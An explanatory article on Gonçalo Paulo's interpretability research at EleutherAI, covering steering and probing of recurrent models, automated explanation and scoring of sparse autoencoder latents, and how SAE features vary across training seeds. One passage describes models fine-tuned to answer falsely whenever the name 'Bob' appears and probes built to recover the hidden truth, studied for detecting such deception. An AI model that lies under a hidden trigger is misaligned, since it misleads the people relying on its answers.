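# Gonçalo Paulo's work on automated interpretation of sparse autoencoder features

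## Gonçalo Paulo, EleutherAI and the problem of explaining a model's features

Gonçalo Paulo is an interpretability researcher at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that releases open language models and tools for studying them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Paulo mostly works on automating this. He has one language model write short descriptions of the internal parts of another, then tests whether the descriptions are accurate. The parts usually come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into many pieces, each of which ideally represents one recognisable thing. Since 2024 he has published an open-source pipeline for describing millions of these pieces, evidence that two training runs on the same data produce different pieces, and a comparison of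 SAEs with a rival kind of network, the transcoder.

Paulo came to the subject from physics. His CV, *Gonçalo Santos Paulo* on hello.cv, lists bachelor's and master's degrees in physics from the University of Lisbon, then a doctorate in theoretical and applied mechanics and a postdoc at Sapienza University of Rome. His doctoral thesis used computer models to study how water enters the pores of water-repellent materials. As a postdoc he studied pores that behave like memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. Paulo, Sun and colleagues published that work as *Hydrophobically gated memristive nanopores for neuromorphic applications* in *Nature Communications* in December 2023, and his first paper on language models followed four months later. As of 2 December 2026, EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists him as a Member of Technical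 Staff on the Interpretability Team.

Nora Belrose heads that team and is his co-author on all the main papers, two of which include notes on who did what. For the first, on recurrent networks, Belrose supplied the idea. Paulo ran the experiments on Mamba, one of the two model families tested, and trained all the tuned lenses, which read a model's predictions off its intermediate layers. Thomas Marshall ran the experiments on the other family, RWKV. The second, *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), began with an idea the two had together. Paulo carried out the experiments and wrote the first draft, while Belrose trained the transcoders, suggested a calibration step and did much of the revision. Two notes are limited evidence, but in both of them Paulo is the main experimenter and Belrose supplied or shared the idea. Both papers acknowledge a grant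 from Open Philanthropy, which funds Paulo and Belrose, and computing from the cloud company CoreWeave. Outside this partnership, Paulo joined Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group drawn from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, Decode and EleutherAI, in an August 2025 report on tracing the chains of internal components that lead a model to an output.

### The first paper: do the tools work on recurrent models?

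Most interpretability tools were developed for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. Its attention mechanism compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent neural networks (RNNs) that avoid this growth by passing a fixed-size state from one token to the next, and they predict text about as well as transformers of equal size. If these models had replaced the transformer, the tools might have become useless. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tested three of the tools on Mamba and RWKV in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). A conference version followed, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025).

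One tool steers a model's behaviour. Contrastive activation addition starts from pairs of prompts that answer the same two-way question in opposite ways, with one answer showing a behaviour such as refusal and the other not. Subtracting one average from the other gives a steering vector for layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \neg z]$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the model's internal vector at the answer letter and $z$ is the behaviour. Adding a multiple of $v_\ell$ while the model runs should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make it less likely. This worked modestly on the RNNs. In Mamba 2.8B, the largest shift in probability was 0.15, for answers that express a survival instinct. In BTLM-3B, a transformer with the same pretraining data, the largest shift was 0.2, for hallucination. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed in either model.

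Paulo, Marshall and Belrose did not find RNNs easier to steer than transformers. They had expected to, because an RNN compresses everything it carries forward into one state. They could steer through the state itself, and a single addition to it just before the reply made RWKV tell a story about dogs in French. But on the behaviour tests, steering through both the state and the ordinary activations had only a slightly larger effect than steering through the activations alone. The abstract's claim that the compressed state can improve some of the methods rests on this small gain.

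The tuned lens transferred more cleanly. It shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer, by passing that layer's activations through a small learned transformation and then the model's normal output step. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth and were better than those of the older logit lens, which skips the learned transformation. Mamba differed at the earliest layers, where the lens gives back the input because the model uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to write them out.

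The last experiment is the most relevant to safety. Paulo and his co-authors fine-tuned eleven copies of Mamba 2.8B, each on a different task, to answer falsely when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and truthfully when "Alice" did. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input, on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. The best probe recovered the true answer with an average AUROC of 0.78, against 0.75 for the same probe on the transformer BTLM (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Its results on Mamba varied widely by task, with 0.98 on judging sentiment and about 0.5 on modular addition and squaring. A separate detector, meant to flag Bob's contexts as abnormal, did slightly worse on Mamba than on BTLM with every type of probe.

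The tools mostly carried over, but they were for reading or steering a model's representations. Paulo and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried to trace mechanisms step by step. That work remains largely undone. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists how recurrent states store and update information among the questions that transformer research has not addressed. Paulo's later work returned to transformers.

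### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. In a transformer each token has a vector of them at every layer. A layer contains two kinds of block: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block or MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that

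$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $F_\ell$ is whatever layer $\ell$ contributes. The running total $h$ is the residual stream. After the last layer, an output matrix turns it into a score for every possible next token.

The hidden units of the MLP are its neurons. The obvious way to study a neuron is to collect passages that activate it and look for what they have in common, but often there is no clear common theme. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition. The network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over a combination of neurons, and each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. On this view, the readable units are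 directions in the space of activations, which researchers have to find.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, no longer believes this, and attributes the old evidence to flaws in early architectures and weak tools. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of language models, reports that MLP neurons are sparse, predictable and open to concise description. If that holds generally, SAEs lose much of their original justification. In Paulo's own comparison, SAE latents scored well above neurons, but he used different models and a simpler method of writing descriptions, so neither result refutes the other.

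An SAE looks for the directions by learning to compress and rebuild activations under a restriction. It has an encoder and a decoder, which *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method that uses an SAE to find where language models differ in performance, writes as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = f(x)\,W_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

In Paulo's work, $x$ is a vector of activations, usually from the residual stream or an MLP's output. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector $f(x)$, whose entries are the latents. Each latent has its own direction, a row of $W_{dec}$, and the decoder adds up these directions, each weighted by how active its latent is, to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while allowing only a few latents to be active at once. Without this limit, the network could copy its input in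 many ways that people couldn't interpret. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) studied SAEs with fewer than 60 latents active at once, although some had 262,000 latents in total.

Two common ways to impose the restriction are an L1 penalty and TopK. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the latents' activations, times a constant $\lambda$, to the training error. This drives weak latents to zero, but it also shrinks the strong ones. If a single latent's correct value is $a$, minimising $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent always comes out too small, and a larger $\lambda$ makes that worse. The number of active latents is also hard to control, since it depends on $\lambda$ only indirectly. TopK avoids both problems by keeping the $k$ largest latents for each token and setting the others to zero. Paulo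 and Belrose used $k = 32$ with 32,768 latents, so exactly one latent in 1,024 can be active on any token. The drawback is that a comma gets as many active latents as a word dense with meaning.

A small reconstruction error does not guarantee that the SAE has kept what the model needs. Researchers usually check this by replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model runs and measuring how much worse it predicts text. They measure prediction with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. For Pythia 160M, a small EleutherAI model, Paulo and Belrose measured a loss of 3.19 nats per token on their test passages, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 4% for the right token.

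Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because further improvements take more compute as the loss falls. He preferred to measure the damage by how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. By his estimate, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream left a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who works on SAEs, basically agreed, and added that the popular alternative, comparing the damage with that from setting the activations to zero, makes SAEs look misleadingly good. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also agreed, but noted that the right scaling curve for converting loss to compute is hard to find.

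Paulo and Belrose could avoid that difficulty because EleutherAI had saved copies of Pythia throughout its training. With one SAE in the residual stream, the model did about as well as a copy that had seen 10% of the data. The figure is rough, since the loss of the saved copies did not fall steadily. For a model of fixed size, a tenth of the data means a tenth of the compute, so the result is at the mild end of Bushnaq's range. That is still a serious drop in performance from a single SAE, and it occurs before anyone has tried to explain what the latents mean.

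### Simulation scoring, and why it did not scale

The method for explaining features came from work on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. Nick Cammarata, who now argues that neurons were readable all along, had the initial idea, and William Saunders devised the scoring.

The procedure has three steps. First, GPT-4 receives passages that activate a neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes the explanation "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Next, in the simulation step, a model that receives only the explanation and a passage predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. Finally, the explanation is scored by the correlation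 between the predicted and true activations, so one that allows perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. The method is appealing because nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds right.

OpenAI applied this to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, with mixed results. OpenAI conceded in its announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. The method also did worse as the model under study got larger. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues then checked whether a neuron was active on all and only the texts that its explanation picked out, and whether changing the neuron changed the model's behaviour accordingly. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or none of the expected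 effect.

SAE latents looked more likely than neurons to have a single meaning, so they seemed better suited to explanation, but they also multiplied the work. SAEs with 262,000 latents on each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, now a small model, would have more than eight million latents in total. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of simulation scoring with 100 passages per latent. The cheaper variant, which gets the predictions for a whole passage at once, costs $3,600 per 100,000 latents with Llama 70B as the simulator and $31,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, it needs the probabilities that the simulator assigns to the tokens of its own prompt, which the companies behind the leading closed models do not provide. Having the simulator write out a prediction for every token instead raises the cost with Claude to $219,100. At that rate, scoring eight million latents would cost more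 than $17 million.

To save money, researchers used few passages per latent, which made a second weakness worse. They ran the simulation only on activating passages, or over-sampled the strongest ones to get a steadier score from few examples. A typical SAE latent is active in less than 0.01% of passages, so at most 100 passages in a million activate it. Suppose its explanation fits all 100 but is slightly too broad and also fits 1% of the rest. Anyone who relied on it would pick out about 10,000 wrong passages along with the 100 right ones, and a test limited to those 100 would not reveal the mistake. Paulo's 2024 pipeline therefore started from a different standard, that a good explanation lets a reader tell the passages that activate a latent from those that do not.

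## How to explain a latent automatically and score the explanation

### From activations to explanations

Paulo and colleagues first ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, an open collection of pretraining text, through the model and recorded where each latent was active. In SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, 30% of the latents in an average layer activated at most 200 times, including 15% that never activated. Only 1% never activated on the Pile, which is closer to the data used to train those SAEs, so some latents go unexplained because of the choice of text.

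An explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 passages that activate the latent, each 32 tokens long. Double angle brackets enclose the active tokens, and a list after each passage gives their activation strengths. The model is prompted to write one short description of what the examples have in common, such as "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". A latent that tracks something over several paragraphs will usually get a poor explanation, because no passage is long enough to show the pattern.

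Most changes to this recipe made little difference. Giving the explainer 60 passages, having it reason step by step, or using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the explainer did not raise scores. One person's explanations of 100 latents scored about as well as Llama 70B's. Only a much smaller explainer, Llama 8B, did clearly worse.

The code is now a library called Delphi. With Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, Paulo and his co-authors also released explanations for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of which has 262,000 latents. The example run in the library's documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, uses the same explainer and amount of text. A LessWrong post, *Automating interpretability with agents*, describes Delphi as the current standard for labelling SAE latents. In its comparison, explanations scored 58% when written by human interpretability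 researchers, 82% when written by an AI agent that could run its own experiments, and 84% when written by Delphi. The researchers' lower score may reflect the test as much as their ability, since people don't usually write explanations with a scoring model in mind.

### Why an explanation is a yes/no classifier

EleutherAI's July 2024 blog post, the first public version of this work, uses the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad. It has high sensitivity, because it covers every case where the latent is active, but low specificity, because it also covers many where the latent is inactive. "Stop after don't" is too narrow. It has high specificity but low sensitivity, because it misses "stop" after "won't". Paulo and colleagues treat the explanation as a yes/no classifier, which penalises both faults.

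This ignores how strongly the latent activates. They justify this by arguing that a latent is almost always at zero, so most of the variance in its activation comes from whether it is active at all. A predictor that outputs either zero or the latent's average non-zero value would capture most of that variance.

In the main experiments, Paulo and colleagues test each explanation on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths, and 100 random non-activating ones. Because the two groups are the same size, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and a random explanation scores about 0.5. The even split also gives false positives too little weight. An explanation that wrongly fits 1% of non-activating passages would make one such mistake on average and lose only half a percentage point, but that error rate would be ruinous in real text,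 where most passages don't activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues recognized that random passages were too easy and suggested drawing some from latents with similar decoder directions, but their main results do not include this harder test.

### The five scores

Detection is the most direct version of the test. A scorer model receives the explanation and five shuffled passages, and predicts whether each passage activates the latent (1) or not (0). It does not have to identify which token activates the latent, so an explanation can score well by describing the right kind of passage.

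Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. Some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether all of them fit the explanation. Fuzzing is the closest of the new scores to simulation, because predicting a sparse latent's activations mostly means finding the few tokens where the latent is not zero.

Surprisal scoring uses a model's ability to predict text. If an explanation is good, reading it first should make activating passages easier to predict. For a passage $x$ and an explanation $z$, the gain is

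$$V(x) = \log p_M(x \mid z) - \log p_M(x \mid \tilde z)$$

where $p_M$ is the probability that the scorer $M$ gives to the passage, and $\tilde z$ is a fixed filler, "Various unrelated sentences". The score is the AUROC of $V$, which is the chance that a random activating passage gains more than a random non-activating one. Embedding scoring works in a similar way but is much cheaper. A small model with 400 million parameters turns the explanation and the passages into vectors, and the AUROC measures whether activating passages lie closer to the explanation.

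Intervention scoring concerns what a latent does to the model's output. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple theme. To score such a latent, Paulo and colleagues let the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the latent turned up. Another model then estimates how probable the explanation is after each continuation:

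$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}\log p_M(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}\log p_M(z \mid g)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $i$ a continuation with the intervention and $g$ one without it. $S$ is positive when the altered text makes the explanation easier to guess. A violent enough intervention would make the model repeat the same word, which is trivial to describe, so the comparison has to hold the strength fixed. The measure of strength is the average divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention:

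$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{KL}\big(p_I(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Latents from a trained SAE scored higher than those from a random one, and real explanations scored higher than shuffled ones. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. So some latents that look meaningless from their inputs have a describable effect, but the correlation is too weak to conclude that most do.

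To check the scores against human judgement, people used a four-point scale to rate how well 81 explanations matched particular passages, 700 in all. The table shows each score's rank correlation with these ratings and the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each. The costs are for Llama 70B, except for embedding scoring, which uses its own small model.

| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 latents |
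|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | not given |
| Embedding | 0.32 | about $50 |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fuzzing costs $6,200 and detection costs $5,500. Running both on eight million latents would cost about $100,000 at the Llama prices, compared with $17 million for token-by-token simulation with Claude. Paulo and colleagues considered this comparison fair because Llama and Claude gave similar fuzzing and detection scores, while simulation worked better with Claude.

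They also put the cost of writing explanations at $200 per million latents, but this figure should not be added to the scoring costs. Those costs imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens. At that price, $200 would buy fewer than 600 tokens per latent, and the 40 passages alone contain 1,280 tokens.

Fuzzing and detection usually agree, and when they don't, the difference can show what is wrong with an explanation. One Gemma latent activates mostly on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its explanation, which describes verbs that link a subject to additional information in a formal or descriptive tone, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could match the explanation to the verb marked in fuzzing. Detection uses unmarked passages, and the explanation was too broad to distinguish them because nearly any English passage contains such a verb.

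### Which passages the explainer should see

Earlier pipelines often showed the explainer only the passages that activated a latent most strongly. For a latent that responds to the word "buffer", the resulting explanation described things that separate or protect, and it scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When Paulo and colleagues sampled passages from the latent's whole range of activation strengths, the new explanation also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93.

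For a latent that responds to descriptions of food, by contrast, the strongest passages produced a better explanation than the wider sample. The explanation written from the strongest passages mentioned meals, leftovers and the pleasure of eating, and scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. The one written from the wider sample vaguely described prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. It scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than chance.

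Sampling passages from across the activation range gives slightly higher scores on average than using only the strongest passages. The median fuzzing score was 0.77 against 0.73, and detection was 0.74 against 0.72. Explanations written from the strongest passages have higher specificity but lower sensitivity, especially for weak activations. Testing them only on the strongest passages would not reveal that loss of sensitivity. Since the better method varies so much between latents, it makes sense to write both explanations and keep whichever scores higher on fresh passages.

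### Testing a latent without an explanation

A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning, or only that the explainer failed to find it. To separate the two, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, removed the explanation. In their intruder test, an evaluator sees five passages, four that activate the latent, all from the same decile of activation strength, and one intruder that does not. The active tokens are marked in the first four, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. The evaluator has to pick out the intruder, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

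Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from four SAEs. They averaged 65% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents in much the same order (rank correlation 0.85), but people generally found them somewhat easier than the models did. This is reassuring because a model that beat people might be relying on patterns no person could recognise.

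The evidence behind these numbers is limited. The human judges had built the test, and all four SAEs came from SmolLM2 135M, a tiny model by current standards. A check with two people covered 40 latents, with only three to five questions per latent. The two people agreed well with each other (0.87), but Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one and 0.69 with the other.

In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different decile of activation strength. If each latent were either on or off and represented a single concept, nobody could find the intruder except by chance. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among strong passages up to 51% of the time, but found a strong intruder among weak passages only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected by chance. Paulo and Belrose concluded that most latents are not both on/off and limited to a single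 concept. A yes/no score leaves out any information that activation strength adds.

They also tried a cheaper method, example embedding scoring, which a model of only 22 million parameters can run. It takes one activating passage $q$ as a query and measures how much closer it lies to $N$ other activating passages $e_i^+$ than to $N$ non-activating ones $e_i^-$:

$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q, e_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(q, e_i^-)\right)$$

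The same calculation on a non-activating query gives the score to compare against when computing an AUROC. The method's correlation with human intruder scores was 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude (Pearson rather than rank correlation). The small model captures the general subject of a passage but is not very sensitive to which token is marked.

### High scores from an untrained model

Paulo and colleagues included a baseline with a random SAE, whose latents point in arbitrary directions. When attached to a trained language model, it scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, far below the 0.76 and 0.74 of a trained SAE. The scores can therefore be used to identify a useless SAE, but this baseline doesn't show whether they can also be used to identify a useless language model.

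In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. They used Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and scored 100 latents per SAE with a pipeline based on Paulo's. Fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in the smallest. Scores dropped to about chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

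A random network has learned nothing, but it still processes the same word similarly each time, so an SAE can find latents for individual words. These latents are easy to describe accurately, which may explain the control result. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models did respond mainly to one or a few tokens, while latents from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. They argue that an average score cannot show whether SAEs learn more from a trained model, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more. The intruder test does not obviously avoid this problem, because a passage with random marks is easy to pick out from four that have the same word marked.

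This is a serious objection to using the scores as evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. It matters less for the original purpose of checking whether a description fits a latent. Anyone who reports an average score should also train an SAE in the same way on a randomised copy of the model and report its average score for comparison.

### Explanations that are too broad

One way to catch an overbroad explanation is to have a model write new text from it and see whether the latent activates. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 on about 300 explanations and found that a significant fraction failed. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gemma latent whose default explanation on Neuronpedia mentions coding syntax and web development. A passage about HTML written from that explanation did not activate it. The latent responds to the programming language Dart, and a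 passage about Dart activated it strongly.

He and colleagues used this test as a training signal. Their explainer proposes several explanations, another model writes texts from each, and training favours the explanation whose texts activate the latent most. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 46% of the texts written from the trained explainer's explanations activated the latent, compared with 39% for GPT-5's explanations and 21% for the default ones. The default explanations came from the small GPT-4o-mini and an older method, so the figures don't directly measure Delphi. The training signal has the opposite bias to simulation. It counts only the strongest activation that an explanation's texts produce, so an explanation that covers only one of a latent's several uses can get the highest score.

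An explanation can also be accurate and still fit many latents. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 latents that researchers had labelled by hand and found that 82% shared their label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents across two models. Detection and fuzzing do not measure this overlap, because they compare an explanation with one latent at a time. McCann expects machine-written labels to do no better but did not test any. Delphi's labels are usually longer than the hand-written ones, which averaged three words.

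Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object to yes/no scoring itself. In their test, a model reads the explanation and ranks three passages by how strongly they activate the latent. They built 80 artificial cases in which a wrong explanation swapped the strong and medium activations. The ranking test scored the right explanation higher in all 80 cases, and yes/no scoring did so in at most 22. Across more than 600 SAEs, the quarter of latents that carry most of the activation scored 61.8% on the ranking test, against 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but these latents matter most for tracing what a model does.

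### Scores that depend on the test set

Paulo's results favour fuzzing, which agreed best with human ratings. But van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that fuzzing scores for individual latents changed considerably when they reworded the explanations, while detection scores held steady. However, the ten latents with the best detection scores on one random draw of passages overlapped with the ten best on another only about as much as chance would predict. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so the problem is worst for anyone who uses the scores to pick particular latents.

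Fuzzing data can also reveal the correct answer without the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, where most activating passages have the strongest token in the exact centre. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers yes whenever the centre token is marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the code. Chen also found a similar flaw in current Delphi, which always marks the same position in non-activating passages. In the few cases where the centre mark pointed to the wrong answer, the scoring models rarely followed it, so they may not have used the clue. Chen recommends reporting, beside every score, the best result that a rule can get without the explanation.

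## How to check whether a second training run finds the same features

An accurate explanation can describe a latent that exists only because of one training run's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested for this by training SAEs that differed only in their seed, the number that sets those weights. Paulo had the idea and ran all the experiments.

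Some researchers hope to use SAEs to list every feature a model uses. A complete list might let them check, for instance, that a model will never lie. This plan assumes that there is one true list and that an SAE can recover it. If both are true, two SAEs trained on the same data should learn the same latents, even with different random seeds.

### Matching the latents of two SAEs

The latents of an SAE have no particular order, so latent 500 in one may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose pair them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

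$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \cos\big(d_i,\ d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ in the first SAE and $d'_{\pi(i)}$ is the direction of its partner in the second. No two latents can have the same partner.

A simpler method gives each latent its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, even if another latent already has that neighbour. The two methods can disagree. Suppose that SAEs A and B have three latents each, with these similarities:

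| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2, and B3 is the nearest neighbour of A3. All three similarities exceed 0.7, so every latent in A seems to have a counterpart, although nothing in A is close to B2. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, and only two of these pairs exceed 0.7. Their total similarity is 2.25, whereas pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 would lower it to 2.00.

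Such conflicts are rare in real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of matched latents with either method. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the sets of latents the two methods matched were 98% the same. This agreement is useful because the Hungarian algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI needed eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory to match SAEs with 131,000 latents.

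Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, as well as a decoder direction. Paulo and Belrose match the encoder and decoder directions separately, and count a latent as shared if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. They call the other latents "orphans" in their 2025 preprint and "unpaired" in the 2026 conference version. The similarities form a high cluster and a low one, which gives some basis for a cut-off, but moving it would still change the percentage of latents counted as shared.

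### How much two runs share

The main experiment used TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M. All were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Two of these SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. With nine SAEs, on average about 35% of each SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

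An earlier blog post by EleutherAI gives 53% for Pythia instead of 42%. It describes the same model, layer, number of latents and amount of training, and reports the same average similarities, so the two figures probably come from the same pair of SAEs. The post's definition of a shared latent doesn't explicitly require the same partner in both matchings, but this can't explain the gap, because the 0.7 threshold already excludes over 99% of the latents whose partners differ. Neither the post nor the paper explains the difference. The 42% figure is better to cite because it is more recent and appears in both versions of the paper.

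Paulo and Belrose found that more latents or a higher $k$ reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. The overlap was similar across the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last layer. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, SAEs on MLP outputs shared more latents than SAEs on the residual stream, but in Pythia they did not. The overlap was higher for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

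Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed several of these patterns on GPT-2. In their main setup, they trained 96 SAEs and counted how often each latent reappeared. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a close match, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table shows some of their results for SAEs with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU is an activation rule that gives each latent its own learned threshold.

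| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found a far smaller unstable share than Paulo's 35%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they used half as many latents and compared only decoder directions, which makes a match easier to find. Longer training did not eliminate unstable features in their setup either, and the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

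### Why the seed matters

EleutherAI's post linked the disagreement to two known faults of SAEs. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one general latent with several specific ones. In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over from a general one on some inputs. For example, an SAE might have one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". If the "lion" latent also carries the first-letter information, the general latent can stay off for "lion", and the SAE uses one fewer active latent. SAEs trained from different seeds could absorb different words with about the same training loss, and so end up with different latents.

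By the time of the paper, Paulo and Belrose doubted that absorption was the main cause. Longer training makes absorption worse, but it made their SAEs agree more. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test was designed for the residual stream. They give a more basic explanation, that the training objective has many local optima and the seed determines which one a run reaches. In the conference version, they add that TopK is discontinuous, since a tiny change can push a latent out of the top $k$ and set it to zero. This may explain why TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than L1 SAEs do.

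Gerasimov and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. The unstable latents of one SAE occupy a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones. This part is roughly the same in every run, but each run learns different directions within it. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed. A latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs had found the region that contained them. This shows that the mechanism can produce orphans, but not that it produces all of them in a real model.

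### What the orphans represent

Many orphans are easy to explain. Paulo and Belrose explained the latents of two Pythia SAEs and gave each explanation a detection score. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words, and the cosine between them was only 0.10. They chose their examples for a high score in one SAE and a low score in the other, so the examples show that such orphans exist but not how common they are. On average, latents that appeared in more SAEs had better explanations.

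A high-scoring explanation is weak evidence that the model uses a feature, since Heap and colleagues got high scores even from models with random weights. Reappearance across seeds is a better test of this. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, explanations could still score well, but the share of features that reappeared across seeds fell sharply.

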